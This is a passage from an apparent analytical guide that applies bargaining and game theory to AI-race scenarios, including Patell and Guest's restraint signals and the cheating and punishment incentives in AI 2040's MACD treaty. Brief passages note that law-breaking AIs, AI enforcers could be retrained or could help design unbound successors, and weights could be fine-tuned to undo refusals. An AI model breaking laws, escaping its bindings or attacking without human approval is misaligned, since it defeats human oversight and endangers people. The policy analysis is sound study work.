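Let p₁ be 0.5 and p₂ be 0.9. If δ is 0.5, the first period contains half the total value of the prize, and giving all of that half to the declining state is enough to keep the peace. If δ is 0.9, the first period contains only a tenth, and the declining state fights even if war costs it as much as the whole prize is worth. A faster shift in power leaves less time to compensate a rival, which is a particular problem in scenarios where AI capabilities take off within months.

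### When the winner promises to share

Many scenarios end with the winner of the race sharing power or benefits. A promise to share could make the race itself much safer, but only if the other side believed it. Armstrong and colleagues give an example in which two teams settle at a 50 percent risk of disaster. If both teams expected the winner to give the loser a third of the prize, neither would gain by dropping from full safety precautions to weaker ones, and the risk would fall to zero.

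A simple test for these endings is to ask what makes sharing better for the winner than taking everything when its advantage is greatest. If the whole prize is worth 1 and the winner has promised to give away 0.44, sharing is better only if the penalty for breaking the promise is more than 0.44. The analyst has to measure that penalty as it would be after the win. A trade embargo might ruin a country today but hardly affect one whose AIs can make whatever it used to import.

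The winner might keep a promise to share because it wants to. Some governments might value other countries' welfare enough to do so, but the analyst needs evidence for this from outside the scenario, and the evidence has to apply to whoever is in office when the promise is due. The winner might also keep its promise because the prize is so large that it won't miss a small part. This reason is more convincing for wealth than for power, since a rival with a real share of power can use it to oppose the winner later.

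The law may not do much to hold a stronger actor to its promises either. *Law-Following AI 3* considers an agreement between two leading nations not to race and to split the economic gains from AGI. It argues that AIs built to do what their owners want would, by default, have incentives to break the law, which makes promises about conduct after AGI harder to believe.

### Can America show that it would spare its rivals?

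Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how America could avoid a preventive attack if its rivals expect it to gain a decisive strategic advantage. By "restraint" they mean that America would not use its advantage to threaten another country's survival, which they call trampling. They don't mean slower development.

In the model, America is either peaceful or aggressive, and only America knows which. The game has three stages. First, America chooses a signal of size m. Second, its rival sees the signal and decides whether to attack. Third, if the rival hasn't attacked, America gains a decisive strategic advantage and either tramples the rival or spares it.

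Suppose war costs each side 2, being trampled costs the rival 20, and an aggressive America values trampling at 10. A peaceful America gains nothing from it. If the signal is a promise with a penalty of m for breaking it, the payoffs are:

| Outcome | America | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| The rival attacks | −2 | −2 |
| America spares the rival | 0 | 0 |
| A peaceful America tramples | −m | −20 |
| An aggressive America tramples | 10 − m | −20 |

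With a penalty of 12, even an aggressive America would lose 2 by trampling, so it spares its rival, and the rival has no reason to attack. In general, the penalty has to be at least as large as the gain from trampling. Both types of America make the same promise, so the rival never learns which type it faces. The promise still works because it changes what an aggressive America would do.

With a penalty of 6, an aggressive America still gains 4 by trampling. The rival should then attack if it thinks there is more than a 10 percent chance that America is aggressive, because it would lose 2 in a war, while its expected loss from waiting is 20 times that chance.

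Patell and Guest compare four kinds of signal, which differ in when America pays.

| Signal | When America pays | Example | Can it prevent an attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks its promise | A public pledge | Yes, if the penalty is large enough |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Mobilising troops | Not by itself |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining a foreign base | Not by itself |
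| Reducible cost | Now, with a refund if it keeps its promise | Assets held by a third party | Yes, if the sum is large enough |

Sunk costs fail because the aggressive type has more to gain from avoiding an attack. In the example, a peaceful America would spend up to 2 to prevent a war, while an aggressive one would spend up to 12 because it would also get to trample its rival. An aggressive America would therefore copy any expense that a peaceful one would accept. Instalments fail for the same reason.

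A signal can separate the two types only in the odd case where an aggressive America prefers war now to holding an advantage it can't use, perhaps because it fears that its rival will catch up. The penalty for breaking the promise must also exceed the gain from trampling by at least the cost of war. The aggressive type then refuses to make the promise, and its rival attacks.

Even a promise that works on paper may fail, because a penalty that looks enormous today may be trivial to a country with powerful AI. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. Voters also might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other countries can punish America only if it still needs something from them.

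The second is the type shift problem, in which a peaceful government turns aggressive or loses office to one that is. If the chance of this is p, Patell and Guest find that the rival refrains from war only if p is at most the cost of war divided by the cost of being trampled, which is 10 percent in the example. This assumes that any government that turns aggressive will trample, but by their earlier result, a large enough penalty would stop it. The real danger is a later government that wants domination too much for the penalty to deter it.

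Patell and Guest are more hopeful when rivals are unsure of the future. A rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that America will get one, or that America would use it to trample anyone. If it puts the chances of these at 60, 50 and 50 percent, each assuming the ones before it, it sees a 15 percent chance of being trampled and should attack. Reassurance that cuts the last figure to 30 percent lowers the total to 9 percent, just below the level at which attacking makes sense. America therefore only has to reduce the risk until war looks worse to the rival, not prove that it is harmless. The reassurance may not have to last forever if the rival expects to catch up.

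### From pledges to locked weapons

The measures that America could begin soon are mostly weak on their own, and Patell and Guest suggest combining them. Diplomacy requires little sacrifice, so it proves little, but regular contact can show that American aims haven't changed. A president could appoint officials known for respecting other countries' sovereignty. Developers could write the same principle into their model specifications, the documents that say how an AI should behave.

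Congress could also tighten its control over the use of force. A 2014 bill would have required the president to consult Congress about combat operations that involve members of the armed forces and last more than a week. It might not have covered an AI-enabled first strike, which might involve no soldiers and end within hours. Congress could also require earlier notice of covert operations and closer oversight of secret weapons programmes. But new rules for AI weapons might suggest to rivals that such weapons are coming, which could alarm them instead of reassuring them.

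Three more speculative measures would put something at stake or physically limit what America could do.

- In an escrow, a third party holds American assets and keeps them if America breaks its promise. Patell and Guest suggest AI chips in a foreign country, which America could go on using remotely. The chips would have to be worth more than domination, and an aggressive America might seize them back.
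- Active shields are weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. Rivals would have to verify the locks, make sure that America had few other weapons, and trust that nobody could fool the sensors. A simpler lock could disable a missile that enters a rival's airspace.
- Automatic degradation would disable American assets, such as military data centres, after an American first strike. The 2015 Iran nuclear deal had a similar mechanism, under which United Nations sanctions returned unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A false alarm could be disastrous.

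Patell and Guest admit that America is very unlikely to accept such limits today, and that it may not be wise to. They conclude that a credible promise is difficult to make if rivals are certain that America will gain a decisive advantage, and more practical if rivals have realistic doubts about this. A scenario in which a single speech reassures Beijing therefore needs to show that Beijing had these doubts.

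### Missing information is a different problem

Fearon's other main explanation for war is private information. A state knows its own strength and resolve better than its rival does, and may exaggerate both to get a better deal. One way to distinguish this from a commitment problem in a scenario is to ask whether the governments would still fight if they could read all of each other's files. If so, they have a commitment problem, but if they would reach a deal, they lacked information.

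Emery-Xu and colleagues model a technology race in which no state can attack or make promises, so their model is about information. They illustrate the danger of guessing with the missile race of the 1950s. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the American air force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. America rapidly built up its own missile force. By 1961, when it learned its mistake, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

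But accurate information can speed up a race. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, America could see that it was narrowly behind, and it launched its own satellite four months later. South Africa, by contrast, built six nuclear weapons in secret without prompting a race with its rivals. These cases fit the model's prediction that openness calms states that are far apart in a race and alarms states that are close. But they are weak evidence for the model, because all four of its cases, including the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, were chosen to illustrate it.

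More information wouldn't prevent the attack in the example of the declining state, which attacks because it correctly foresees its decline. If it had underestimated the coming shift, it might have accepted the deal. Better intelligence about a rival's AI progress could therefore lead to war sooner. Patell and Guest's model contains both problems, because America's type is private information and the rival also has to worry about what an aggressive America would do with its advantage.

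*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies both of Fearon's explanations to the period before superintelligence and considers commitment the more important. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give reasons to doubt that a preventive war would follow. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not destroy the rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine a country going to war with a nuclear power over apparently harmless research. But they note that America risked nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba, and they think a preventive war would be more likely if a rival's AIs were visibly and rapidly improving themselves.

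### What could hold a winner to its promise?

Treaty proposals rely on verification more than any other remedy. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would have America and China limit the size of training runs and track AI chips, because neither trusts the other. Katzke and Futerman argue that strong enforcement is probably unnecessary, since no state would want to build superintelligence if it had even limited trust that others weren't building it.

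That is reasonable if the game is a stag hunt and neither side has won yet. Verification can then prevent the shift in power, or reveal it while the other side can still respond. It helps much less after one side has won. Inspectors can report that the winner has stopped paying, but in the example above the declining state would already know that and could do nothing about it.

Shared control is meant to prevent any one party from taking everything. *Freeing Thucydides* points out that the American states handed control of military power to a federal government, and that members of the European Union gave up some sovereignty in exchange for enforced cooperation. In a shared AI project, the risk is that one partner could seize the whole system. If a partner with a half share would lose it in a failed attempt, it should try only if its chance of success is above 50 percent. If it would keep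 its half after failing, it should try however small the chance. When a joint project's computers are all in one country and guarded by that country's soldiers, that country may in practice control the project alone.

Fearon's model most directly supports transfers in advance as a remedy. He notes that a rising state can have reason to give away or limit the sources of its new strength. In European diplomacy, states that gained territory sometimes allowed their rivals compensating gains. This is harder for an AI leader because most of the prize doesn't exist until the AI does, but the leader can share what it has along the way. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. The pact can sometimes be self-enforcing, but when the rewards of leading are high, its success depends on the size of the gap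 between the leader and the laggard.

The leader also can't take back knowledge the way it could take back land or money. But knowledge can change the balance of power, which may create a new commitment problem. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad. According to Fearon, one of the main reasons was that the Finns expected him to use the advantage to demand more. The countries went to war that winter.

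Powell's analysis suggests making such transfers gradually. If each concession changes the balance only slightly, the states can keep adjusting their bargain without fighting. But if war would destroy a fifth of the prize and both sides are patient, a single concession that raises one side's chance of winning by more than 25 percentage points can make war unavoidable. Monthly shipments of chips are therefore safer than handing over the best model's weights all at once.

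The newest proposal is to have AI systems enforce the deal. *Freeing Thucydides* argues that powerful AI could be the enforcer that rival states have always lacked, because it could punish cheating and check secrets without revealing them. It adds that neither side would have to trust the AI completely, as long as the agreement was better than war or falling hopelessly behind. *Treaty-Following AI* considers AI agents that obey treaties, and lists continuing to enforce early promises to share benefits among the challenges AI agreements may face.

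A winner could still retrain the enforcer, replace it, or build another system outside its reach. Patell and Guest point out that developers can't yet make AIs refuse requests reliably, and that anyone with a model's weights can cheaply undo its training. An AI bound by a promise might also help design a successor that isn't bound by it. Preventing all this would mean making the AI's goals very hard to change, which is dangerous if those goals are wrong. The two sides would also have to install the enforcer before either gained a decisive advantage, and the technology might not be ready by then.

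Even a reliable enforcer could make matters worse. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that the ability to make binding commitments also enables extortion and brinkmanship. For example, a country could instruct an AI to attack unless its rival gives up nine-tenths of the prize, and have no way to overrule the AI afterwards. If a scenario includes such a system, the writer should specify who instructs it and whether the other side can make a binding commitment first.

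## A worked check: cheating on the deal in AI 2040

Larsen and colleagues designed the treaty in *AI 2040: Plan A* so that America and China would both gain from it, even if each expected the other to cheat as much as it could. The scenario contains enough numbers to test with a game whether they would.

### The terms of the deal

In the scenario, the two countries make the deal around 2029 and have the necessary equipment in place in 2030. Only a few companies can design the most advanced AI chips and few factories can make them, so both governments tell these firms to supply only licensed customers, and send inspectors to check. Existing chips are harder to account for. The largest data centres use as much electricity as a power plant produces, so they are hard to hide, and sales records should reveal most of the other chips. According to *Introducing Plan A*, the AI Futures Project expects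 the two countries to find 98.5 percent of existing chips.

These chips go to licensed data centres that the other country's auditors can inspect, where monitoring devices show both sides what the chips are doing. The devices would take a year or two to develop. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* puts the cost of the initial hardware at less than $10 billion, plus 0.1 to 1 percent of the price of each new data centre. Friedman points out that, by the project's own assessment, some of the core work is behind schedule or hasn't begun.

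Companies must publish how they train their models, but not the weights. Both countries keep to the same ceiling on AI capability and raise it together until the mid-2030s, when they pause with AI about as capable as the best human experts. Superintelligence follows in 2040.

The last part of the deal is mutually assured compute destruction, or MACD. "Compute" means computing power, here the world's stock of AI chips. That stock keeps growing during the deal, so if the deal collapsed, the race would resume with far more compute. Each country therefore puts its new data centres where the other can destroy them without attacking the owner's homeland. America builds in Mongolia and China builds in Canada. The chips also stop working unless they keep receiving encrypted "continue" messages from the rival. Each side keeps a reserve that the other can't destroy, about the size of its stock before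 the deal, so destroying the rest should return both to roughly where they started.

### Four decisions

*AI 2040* includes a branch in which China tries to build superintelligence in secret, so in this tree China is the player that might cheat. The roles can be reversed.

| Decision | Who decides | What the player weighs |
|---|---|---|
| Sign the deal | Both countries | The deal, including any cheating, against an open race |
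| Start a covert project | China | A small chance of winning against the risk of punishment |
| Punish the project, if it comes to light | America | Stopping the project against losing its own data centres |
| Retaliate | China | Destroying America's data centres against leaving them running |

A chance node follows the second decision. The project may succeed, fail undetected, or be discovered. The scenario gives some of the numbers, but not how much each country values each outcome.

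| Number | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Existing chips that the two countries find | 98.5% | AI Futures Project |
| Compute of the covert project | About 500,000 H100 equivalents | AI Futures Project |
| World compute at the start of 2029 | About 200 million H100 equivalents | AI Futures Project |
| Chance that the covert project wins | Below 10% | AI Futures Project |
| Chance that a failed project goes unnoticed | 50% | Illustrative |
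| Gains, losses and America's confidence in its evidence | Several values | Illustrative |

An H100 equivalent is the computing power of one H100, a widely used AI chip made by Nvidia.

### Is a covert project worth starting?

A covert project wins only if it stays hidden and advances fast enough. *AI 2040* puts the chance of this at less than 10 percent and concludes that the strategy "would not be worth taking in the first place". A reader quotes and disputes this passage on the AI Futures Project's blog.

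That conclusion needs more than a low probability. Let w be the chance of winning, G China's gain from winning compared with complying, u the chance that a failed project goes unnoticed, and P China's loss if America punishes it. Suppose for now that America punishes every project it finds. Cheating pays if

wG > (1 − w)(1 − u)P.

If w is 10 percent and u is 50 percent, the left side is 0.1G and the right side is 0.45P, so cheating is worthwhile once G exceeds 4.5P. The next table shows this threshold, as a multiple of P, for other cases.

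| Chance of winning | No failure goes unnoticed | Half go unnoticed | 90% go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 4.5 | 0.9 |
| 5% | 19 | 9.5 | 1.9 |
| 1% | 99 | 49.5 | 9.9 |

The winner would have a superintelligence that no rival could match, so a government might well value G at many times P. If most failures go unnoticed, even a 5 percent chance of winning can make cheating worthwhile.

The low value of w comes mainly from the compute gap. One reader asked why a covert project would need until about 2044 to finish roughly a year's work when it could copy everyone else's published research. The AI Futures Project replied that compute is a key driver of progress. The covert project has about 500,000 H100 equivalents. The world has about 200 million, roughly half of them used for AI research, so the covert project has about one for every 200 used for research elsewhere.

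The essay *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, from the research nonprofit Forethought, cites the AI Futures Project's estimate that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, about five times faster. By that rule of thumb, a project with one two-hundredth of the compute would be about 40 times slower. A year's work would take about 40 years, less any time saved by copying published research, so an estimate of more than a decade is plausible.

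But the result is sensitive to the number of hidden chips. The project's supplement on covert projects, which a reader quotes under *Additional research for Plan A* (2026), estimates that China could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without giving America unambiguous evidence. The median is about 1.5 million H100 equivalents, before allowing for later detection. By the same rule of thumb, tripling the chips would roughly double the speed, so a project that would have taken 14 years would take six or seven and could finish before 2040. This extrapolation is rough, and a larger project would be easier to find. *Introducing Plan A* reports that even hiding 1.5 percent of a country's chips would leave it more than a decade from victory.

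A covert project could also win by discovering a method efficient enough to need few chips. A reply in the comments on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* says that such breakthroughs have been rare and that there is no reason for them to become more common under the deal. One commenter on the scenario also estimates that most AI chips fail after about five years of use, which would be a serious problem for a project that couldn't buy replacements.

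The value of u depends partly on future technology. In the scenario, reliable lie detectors and better ways of auditing AI leave both governments very confident by 2040 that no covert project exists. In a reply in the same comment thread, the AI Futures Project estimates the chance of such lie detectors at about two-thirds if AI pauses at the level of top human experts. Suppose u would be 10 percent with the lie detectors and 80 percent without them. The weighted average is then 33 percent, and with w at 10 percent, cheating is worthwhile if G exceeds 6P. If the lie detectors never arrive, that threshold falls to 1.8P.

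Fear of AI can lower G, just as it made racing less attractive in the one-shot games. Suppose a superintelligence that China controls is worth 6P to it, one that it doesn't control would do 6P of harm, and m is the chance of losing control. If m is zero, G is 6P, which is above the 4.5P threshold, so cheating is worthwhile. If m is above 12.5 percent, G is below 4.5P and China complies. The risk may be much higher than that for a small team working in secret with few chips to spare for safety research.

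Some commenters on the scenario think this fear would be enough, since governments alarmed enough to sign the deal would be too alarmed to build superintelligence alone. Another replies that each country could still gain power by building slightly better AI than the deal allows. If both governments thought AI was very dangerous, they would set a lower ceiling and still be tempted to exceed it. The tree lacks this option. A project aiming just above the ceiling would have a smaller prize but also a lower m and probably a higher u. According to a further comment, countries sometimes honour their commitments even when they would gain by cheating, and an analyst would have to include this in the payoffs.

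### Would America punish the cheat?

So far, America has punished every project it found. To test this, start with China's decision to retaliate.

Suppose America destroys China's data centres in 2040. By Forethought's estimates, the world then has about 10,000 times as much compute as it had in 2030, with 35 percent belonging to America and 20 percent to China. China would have only its protected reserve left, which is about 8 percent of the world's compute before the deal. America's data centres would have over 40,000 times as much. If China retaliated, America would also fall back on its reserve, and the ratio would fall to ten to one. China has a strong reason to retaliate, so America should expect it to.

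America therefore has to compare losing its own data centres, K, with the harm it would suffer if the covert project won, H. Punishment prevents that harm only if the evidence is right (probability b), the project would otherwise have won (x), and the destruction stops it (s). America should punish if

bxsH > K.

With b at 70 percent, x at 10 percent and s at 80 percent, H has to be about 18 times K.

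A low chance of success discourages China from cheating, but it also gives America little reason to punish cheating. If America thought the project had a 60 percent chance of winning, H would need to be only three times K. *AI 2040* may therefore be right that a small covert project would probably fail, but the threat to destroy everybody's compute in response to one would still not be very believable.

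Destroying the data centres in Canada might also leave the covert project running, because they hold the chips that China declared and the project uses chips that inspectors failed to find. Unless America also located and disabled the secret site, s could be close to zero.

The evidence would probably be disputed. In the comments on *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay, its author compares MACD with nuclear deterrence. Radar can show that missiles are in the air, and each side knows that the other has radar. Signs of dangerous AI research would be more like a divided panel of experts announcing that somebody may have launched a missile. If America's confidence in its evidence fell from 70 to 35 percent, H would have to be about 36 times K.

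Forethought thinks this decision is the weakest part of MACD. To prevent a quick recovery, the punishing country would also have to destroy the other's chip factories and AI-powered industry, and expect to lose its own. By the later 2030s, these could make up most of the physical economy. A new president may also be less afraid of AI, and companies would fight the decision. Forethought notes that Nvidia successfully lobbied the American government to remove export controls on its chips, when much less was at stake.

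Forethought considers a case in which America cheats. China then has about 57 percent as much compute as America, and only 10 percent as much after both sides destroy each other's data centres. Punishing America this way would therefore weaken China's relative position and strengthen America's. By this measure, America's threat of punishment is more credible than China's, so America has more freedom to cheat. It might even welcome a flimsy excuse to destroy both countries' data centres.

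*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* warns of a similar abuse by China, which might trigger the destruction if its economy depended less on AI chips than America's did. China might also hesitate to give this power to an unstable American president. Friedman adds that each country may feel pressure to strike first in a crisis, before it loses the chance. The data centres in Mongolia and Canada are exposed by design, unlike nuclear submarines.

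A smaller punishment, such as America withholding its "continue" messages for a week, would be easier to carry out. If China did the same in return, and this made both K and P one-twentieth as large, America would punish once H exceeded nine-tenths of the original K. But China would then cheat if G exceeded 0.225 times the original P, so a punishment that a government is willing to carry out may be too mild to deter cheating.

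The deal also gives the two governments no agreed way to settle a dispute before it reaches this point. In a 2031 episode, a Chinese company finds a way for AI systems to keep learning after their release. American regulators want to ban it, while Chinese regulators think it is safe. The American president phones Xi Jinping, they bargain and threaten each other, and Xi agrees to a ban if America adopts one too. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that treaties normally exist to replace this kind of contest with rules, and that neither government would want to expose its economy without knowing those rules.

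In reply, the AI Futures Project says its team debated how much structure to include and would gladly adopt a better proposal. It also argues that open research and MACD would improve on the status quo even if governments handled each dispute as it arose. That defends the deal as policy, but the game tree is still incomplete, because nobody can say what counts as a breach until the two leaders have finished arguing.

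To fix this, Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval when they detect a violation. That would make the threat credible, but a false alarm could destroy much of the world economy. The systems would also need a clear definition of a violation, which the deal lacks.

### The dry tinder problem

China could also cheat openly by seizing its declared data centres and starting an intelligence explosion there. The deal makes this more dangerous every year. Forethought compares the deal to halting a fire outside a city and then filling the city with buildings made of dry tinder.

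Compute grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, and another hundredfold by 2040. Applying the AI Futures Project's rule of thumb to an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 gives these times:

| Year in which the deal breaks down | Speed compared with 2030 | Length of the explosion |
|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 25 times | About 15 days |
| 2040 | About 600 times | About 14 hours |

Software adds to the danger. Companies have to publish their new algorithms, and the countries then decide which are too dangerous to use. A defector could use all the banned ones at once.

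If America needed three days to notice the breach, reach a decision and destroy the data centres, it could stop the explosion in 2033 but not in 2040. The deal would therefore not work with the long monitoring lags that are acceptable in some treaties. Even a response partway through the explosion might be too late, because the defector could have copied its new models to another site. The defector could also have moved troops in to defend its data centres, so Forethought suggests banning each country's military from the area around them.

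In the cheating inequality, this breach has a much higher w than a small covert project, and u is zero because everyone would notice a failed attempt. If w is 50 percent, seizing the data centres is worthwhile once G exceeds P. A country that suspects its rival of planning the same thing also has a reason to move first.

More countries also gain the ability to do this during the 2030s. If Europe catches up, some of its data centres would presumably have to be within China's reach and others within America's. America would then depend on China to punish part of a European breach, and couldn't stop Europe and China if they cheated together.

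Forethought raised this problem while the scenario was still a draft, and MACD is the AI Futures Project's answer. Forethought's alternative is to stop building chips and factories and let capability grow slowly through better software. This would leave less hardware available for a rapid AI buildup if the deal broke down, but improved software, unlike chips, leaks to covert projects. The AI Futures Project says it favours growth in compute for this reason, although it agrees that limiting compute would be easier to enforce.

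A software-based deal therefore makes an open breach less tempting but a secret one more tempting. If leaked software raised the covert project's w from 10 to 25 percent, with u still at 50 percent, cheating would pay once G exceeded 1.5P rather than 4.5P. Better security could prevent some leaks, and Forethought also proposes favouring software that runs well only on very large or specialised systems. Forethought leans towards starting with software because adding chips later would be easier than persuading countries to destroy chips they already had, but it isn't sure which approach is safer.

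How much the dry tinder matters depends on what would happen without a deal. If the race would almost certainly kill everyone, making it a hundred times faster changes little. If the race has about a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, and a shortage of compute would have prevented an intelligence explosion, the deal could create a danger that wouldn't otherwise exist.

### Would either country sign?

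In the scenario, China signs the deal because it shares America's fears about AI and is losing the race, so an enforced tie is an improvement. The reader who disputed the scenario's view of covert projects thinks China would do better to sign and then cheat. Even if its covert project failed, China would benefit because the deal would have slowed America down.

This benefit doesn't give China a reason to cheat once it has signed, because America slows down whether or not China complies. If a discovered project would end the deal, China would lose the benefit too, which makes P larger. Slowing America could also help China less than the objection assumes. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, argues in the 80,000 Hours interview that Chinese progress largely builds on American progress, so slowing America would also slow China.

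But the objection matters at the first decision, when China chooses whether to sign. Suppose refusing the deal is worth 0 to China, slowing America is worth 2, and accepting foreign inspectors and limits is worth −3. If China would comply, signing is worth −1, so it refuses. If G is 20, P is 1, w is 10 percent and u is 50 percent, a covert project adds 1.55 on average. Signing and cheating is then worth 0.55, so China signs. A signature might therefore mean only that China expects to cheat.

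America might accept the deal even if it expects China to cheat. Another reader of the AI Futures Project's blog describes the plan as America giving up part of its lead in exchange for several years of research on controlling AI, knowing that China will cheat a little and eventually leave. On this view, the deal can be worth signing even if compliance isn't an equilibrium, as long as China is unlikely to win by cheating.

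America would give up a lot, though. Forethought puts America's share of compute before the deal at 80 percent and China's at 8 percent. By 2040 their shares are 35 and 20 percent, and China can also read all the published research. If the deal collapsed and neither side destroyed the other's data centres, China would be in a much stronger position than it is today. Forethought fears this could end in a global dictatorship, although it thinks the plan reduces the risk of AI takeover by much more than it raises the risk of dictatorship.

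Friedman argues that the concessions most likely to attract Beijing are the ones Washington would find hardest to accept, while a deal that preserved America's lead would look to Beijing like containment. The blogger Zvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, agrees that it may be hard to find terms both sides would accept, but he replies that the deal offers large gains to share and that many peace treaties looked impossible until they were signed. This reply works only if both governments care about more than their relative position. If America values its lead exactly as much as China values removing it, no division of that lead can satisfy both. A shared fear of losing control of AI means both can gain from a deal that reduces that risk.

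China may not think it is losing, either. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* puts America's lead in AI models at perhaps eight months, and notes that China leads in batteries, industrial robots, electricity and much else. The AI Futures Project concedes that a confident China would have less reason to sign, but says America would then have more, because the side that is falling behind generally wants a deal. However, both have to want one at the same time. This is most likely while each thinks it might lose, and that period could be short.

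China's leaders might also refuse a deal that benefited their country. A commenter on the scenario points out that the deal would make ordinary Chinese people much richer but could leave the leadership with less power at home and abroad. Another replies that the leaders would be in more danger if America won the race. The first decision in the tree should therefore use the leaders' payoffs rather than the country's, because the leaders might prefer a weaker AI industry that they control to a share in a stronger one.

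### A deal without the safeguards

The tree has moves for two governments, but the deal also affects their citizens and every other country. In *AI 2040*, other countries follow the rules in exchange for data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth. *Introducing Plan A* describes these countries as observers who don't really vote. Citizens get some privacy, including a limited supply of AI services that keep no record of their conversations.

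In the comments on *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, one critic argues that America and China would do better to agree on a version without these protections. For any plan that limits the power of those who carry it out, there is a similar plan without the limits that they would prefer. The two countries could keep the inspections and MACD, for example, but use their access to the data centres to read everyone's conversations.

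A Nash check would miss this because the two governments change strategy together. The new arrangement could also last, since neither would gain by restoring privacy on its own. MACD doesn't prevent it either, because each government threatens to punish the other for dangerous research, and nobody threatens to punish both for spying on their own citizens.

The AI Futures Project replies that AI tends to concentrate power under any plan, and that several governments sharing control would be far better than one dictator. It says open research would help the public notice abuses, which might keep some of those governments democratic. It also says the plan would still work with many more private AI services. Another commenter expects companies in different countries to compete on privacy, and European governments to audit one another because none would want the others reading its secrets.

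To include these replies in the game, an analyst would have to add voters, companies and other governments as players and give them moves that could hurt the two main powers. A voter who sees the abuse but can't remove the government doesn't change the government's payoff.

### The assumptions that carry the result

Suppose G is 3P, w is 10 percent, u is 50 percent, and America always punishes. A covert project then has an expected gain of 0.3P and an expected loss of 0.45P, so China complies. Changing one number at a time tests how much this result depends on each.

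| Assumption | Starting value | China cheats if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the covert project wins | 10% | Above 14% |
| Chance that a failed project goes unnoticed | 50% | Above 67% |
| Chance that America punishes a project it finds | 100% | Below 67% |
| Gain from winning, as a multiple of P | 3 | Above 4.5 |

Smaller changes are enough if they happen together. China also cheats if w is 12 percent, u is 55 percent and America punishes 85 percent of the time.

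The AI Futures Project estimated only the first of these four numbers, and its estimate assumes that America carries out its policies competently. The estimate also depends on when the deal begins. *Additional research for Plan A* warns that covert projects would be much more worrying if the deal started deep into an intelligence explosion, because a cheater would have less work left to do.

The third number is probably the most doubtful, since America would be destroying its own data centres to stop a project that it expected to fail. If America punished only one in five discovered projects, China would cheat whenever G exceeded 0.9P, even with w at 10 percent. The deal could still survive if China feared losing control of its own superintelligence, or if America could punish a discovered project with less harm to itself, for example by cutting off China's access to the shared AI systems.

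The AI Futures Project says its team had different intuitions about covert projects and remains quite uncertain. It is asking other researchers to improve the analysis and look for new ways to prevent, deter or detect such projects. Better detection would help in this tree by lowering u for China and raising b for America.

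## What is lost when a story becomes a game

Most of the games so far treat a government or company as one player, give it a short list of options and fix its payoffs from the start. Each simplification makes a game easier to solve but can also reverse the conclusion about whether anyone would defect.

### Committees as single players

In *AI 2027*, a committee votes on whether OpenBrain carries on or slows down. A game that treats OpenBrain as a single player replaces that vote with a ranking of outcomes, but a committee may not have a ranking. For example, three hypothetical members choosing between carrying on with Agent-4, slowing down while they control it more tightly, and shutting it down might have preferences that don't combine into a single ranking.

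| Member | Likes best | Would accept | Likes least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racer | Carry on | Slow down | Shut down |
| Moderate | Slow down | Shut down | Carry on |
| Sceptic | Shut down | Carry on | Slow down |

Slowing down is the sceptic's last choice because it would give up the company's lead and still leave Agent-4 running. Two of the three members prefer carrying on to slowing down, two prefer slowing down to shutting down, and two prefer shutting down to carrying on. The majority preferences form a cycle, so no option beats both of the others.

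If the members vote on two options at a time, the result depends on the order. If they first vote between slowing down and shutting down, slowing down wins but then loses to carrying on. If they first vote between carrying on and slowing down, carrying on wins but then loses to shutting down. No payoffs for "OpenBrain" can represent this dependence on order. The chair who sets the order may have more influence than anyone else, and a game that treats OpenBrain as a single player leaves the chair out.

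Splitting the company into its members causes a different problem. Suppose five members choose between two options by majority vote. All five want to slow down but vote to carry on. Nobody can change the result alone, so this absurd vote is still a Nash equilibrium. To exclude it, the analyst has to add another requirement, for example that members never vote for the option they like less when doing so can't help them.

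### Options that nobody has listed

A Nash check compares a strategy only with the alternatives in the game. In an earlier example, country B stayed in a treaty because it had only a 60 percent chance of hiding a large training run. If its engineers later find a way to train the system on ordinary office computers, that chance rises to 90 percent. Cheating is then worth 3.7 on average, compared with 3 for staying, so B cheats.

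An analyst can't add a branch to the game for a way of hiding violations that nobody has invented, but can calculate how well it would have to work. In this game, any method with more than a 67 percent chance of escaping detection would break the treaty. If a slightly better method than those already known would be enough, the treaty is much weaker than passing the test suggests.

Players can also overlook what an option will lead to. In the winter of 1853–54, leaders of the American Democratic Party gave in to the South and agreed to repeal the Missouri Compromise, which had kept slavery out of much of the western territories. *Analytic Narratives Revisited* (Bates, Greif and colleagues, 2000) calls this the party's biggest blunder between 1828 and 1860. The leaders wanted to restore the balance between North and South, but they only dimly saw that the party system was about to collapse.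 Their decision helped destroy it and prepared the way for the Republicans.

A game tree based on what those leaders could see would have no branch in which a new party takes the presidency, and giving in might well be the best choice. If that branch were added, giving in could be a terrible choice. The smaller tree is better for explaining what the leaders did, while the larger one is better for judging whether they should have done it. Someone checking a scenario needs to decide which question they want to answer.

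### Players who see different games

In both trees in that example, all players still see the same game. In the 1970s the operational researcher Peter Bennett introduced hypergames for situations in which they don't. A hypergame contains a separate game for each player, with the options and payoffs that this player believes everyone has.

Suppose countries A and B both have the stag hunt payoffs from the start of this reference, so each likes mutual restraint best. But A believes that B would most like to race alone. A therefore thinks it is in this game, with its own payoff first:

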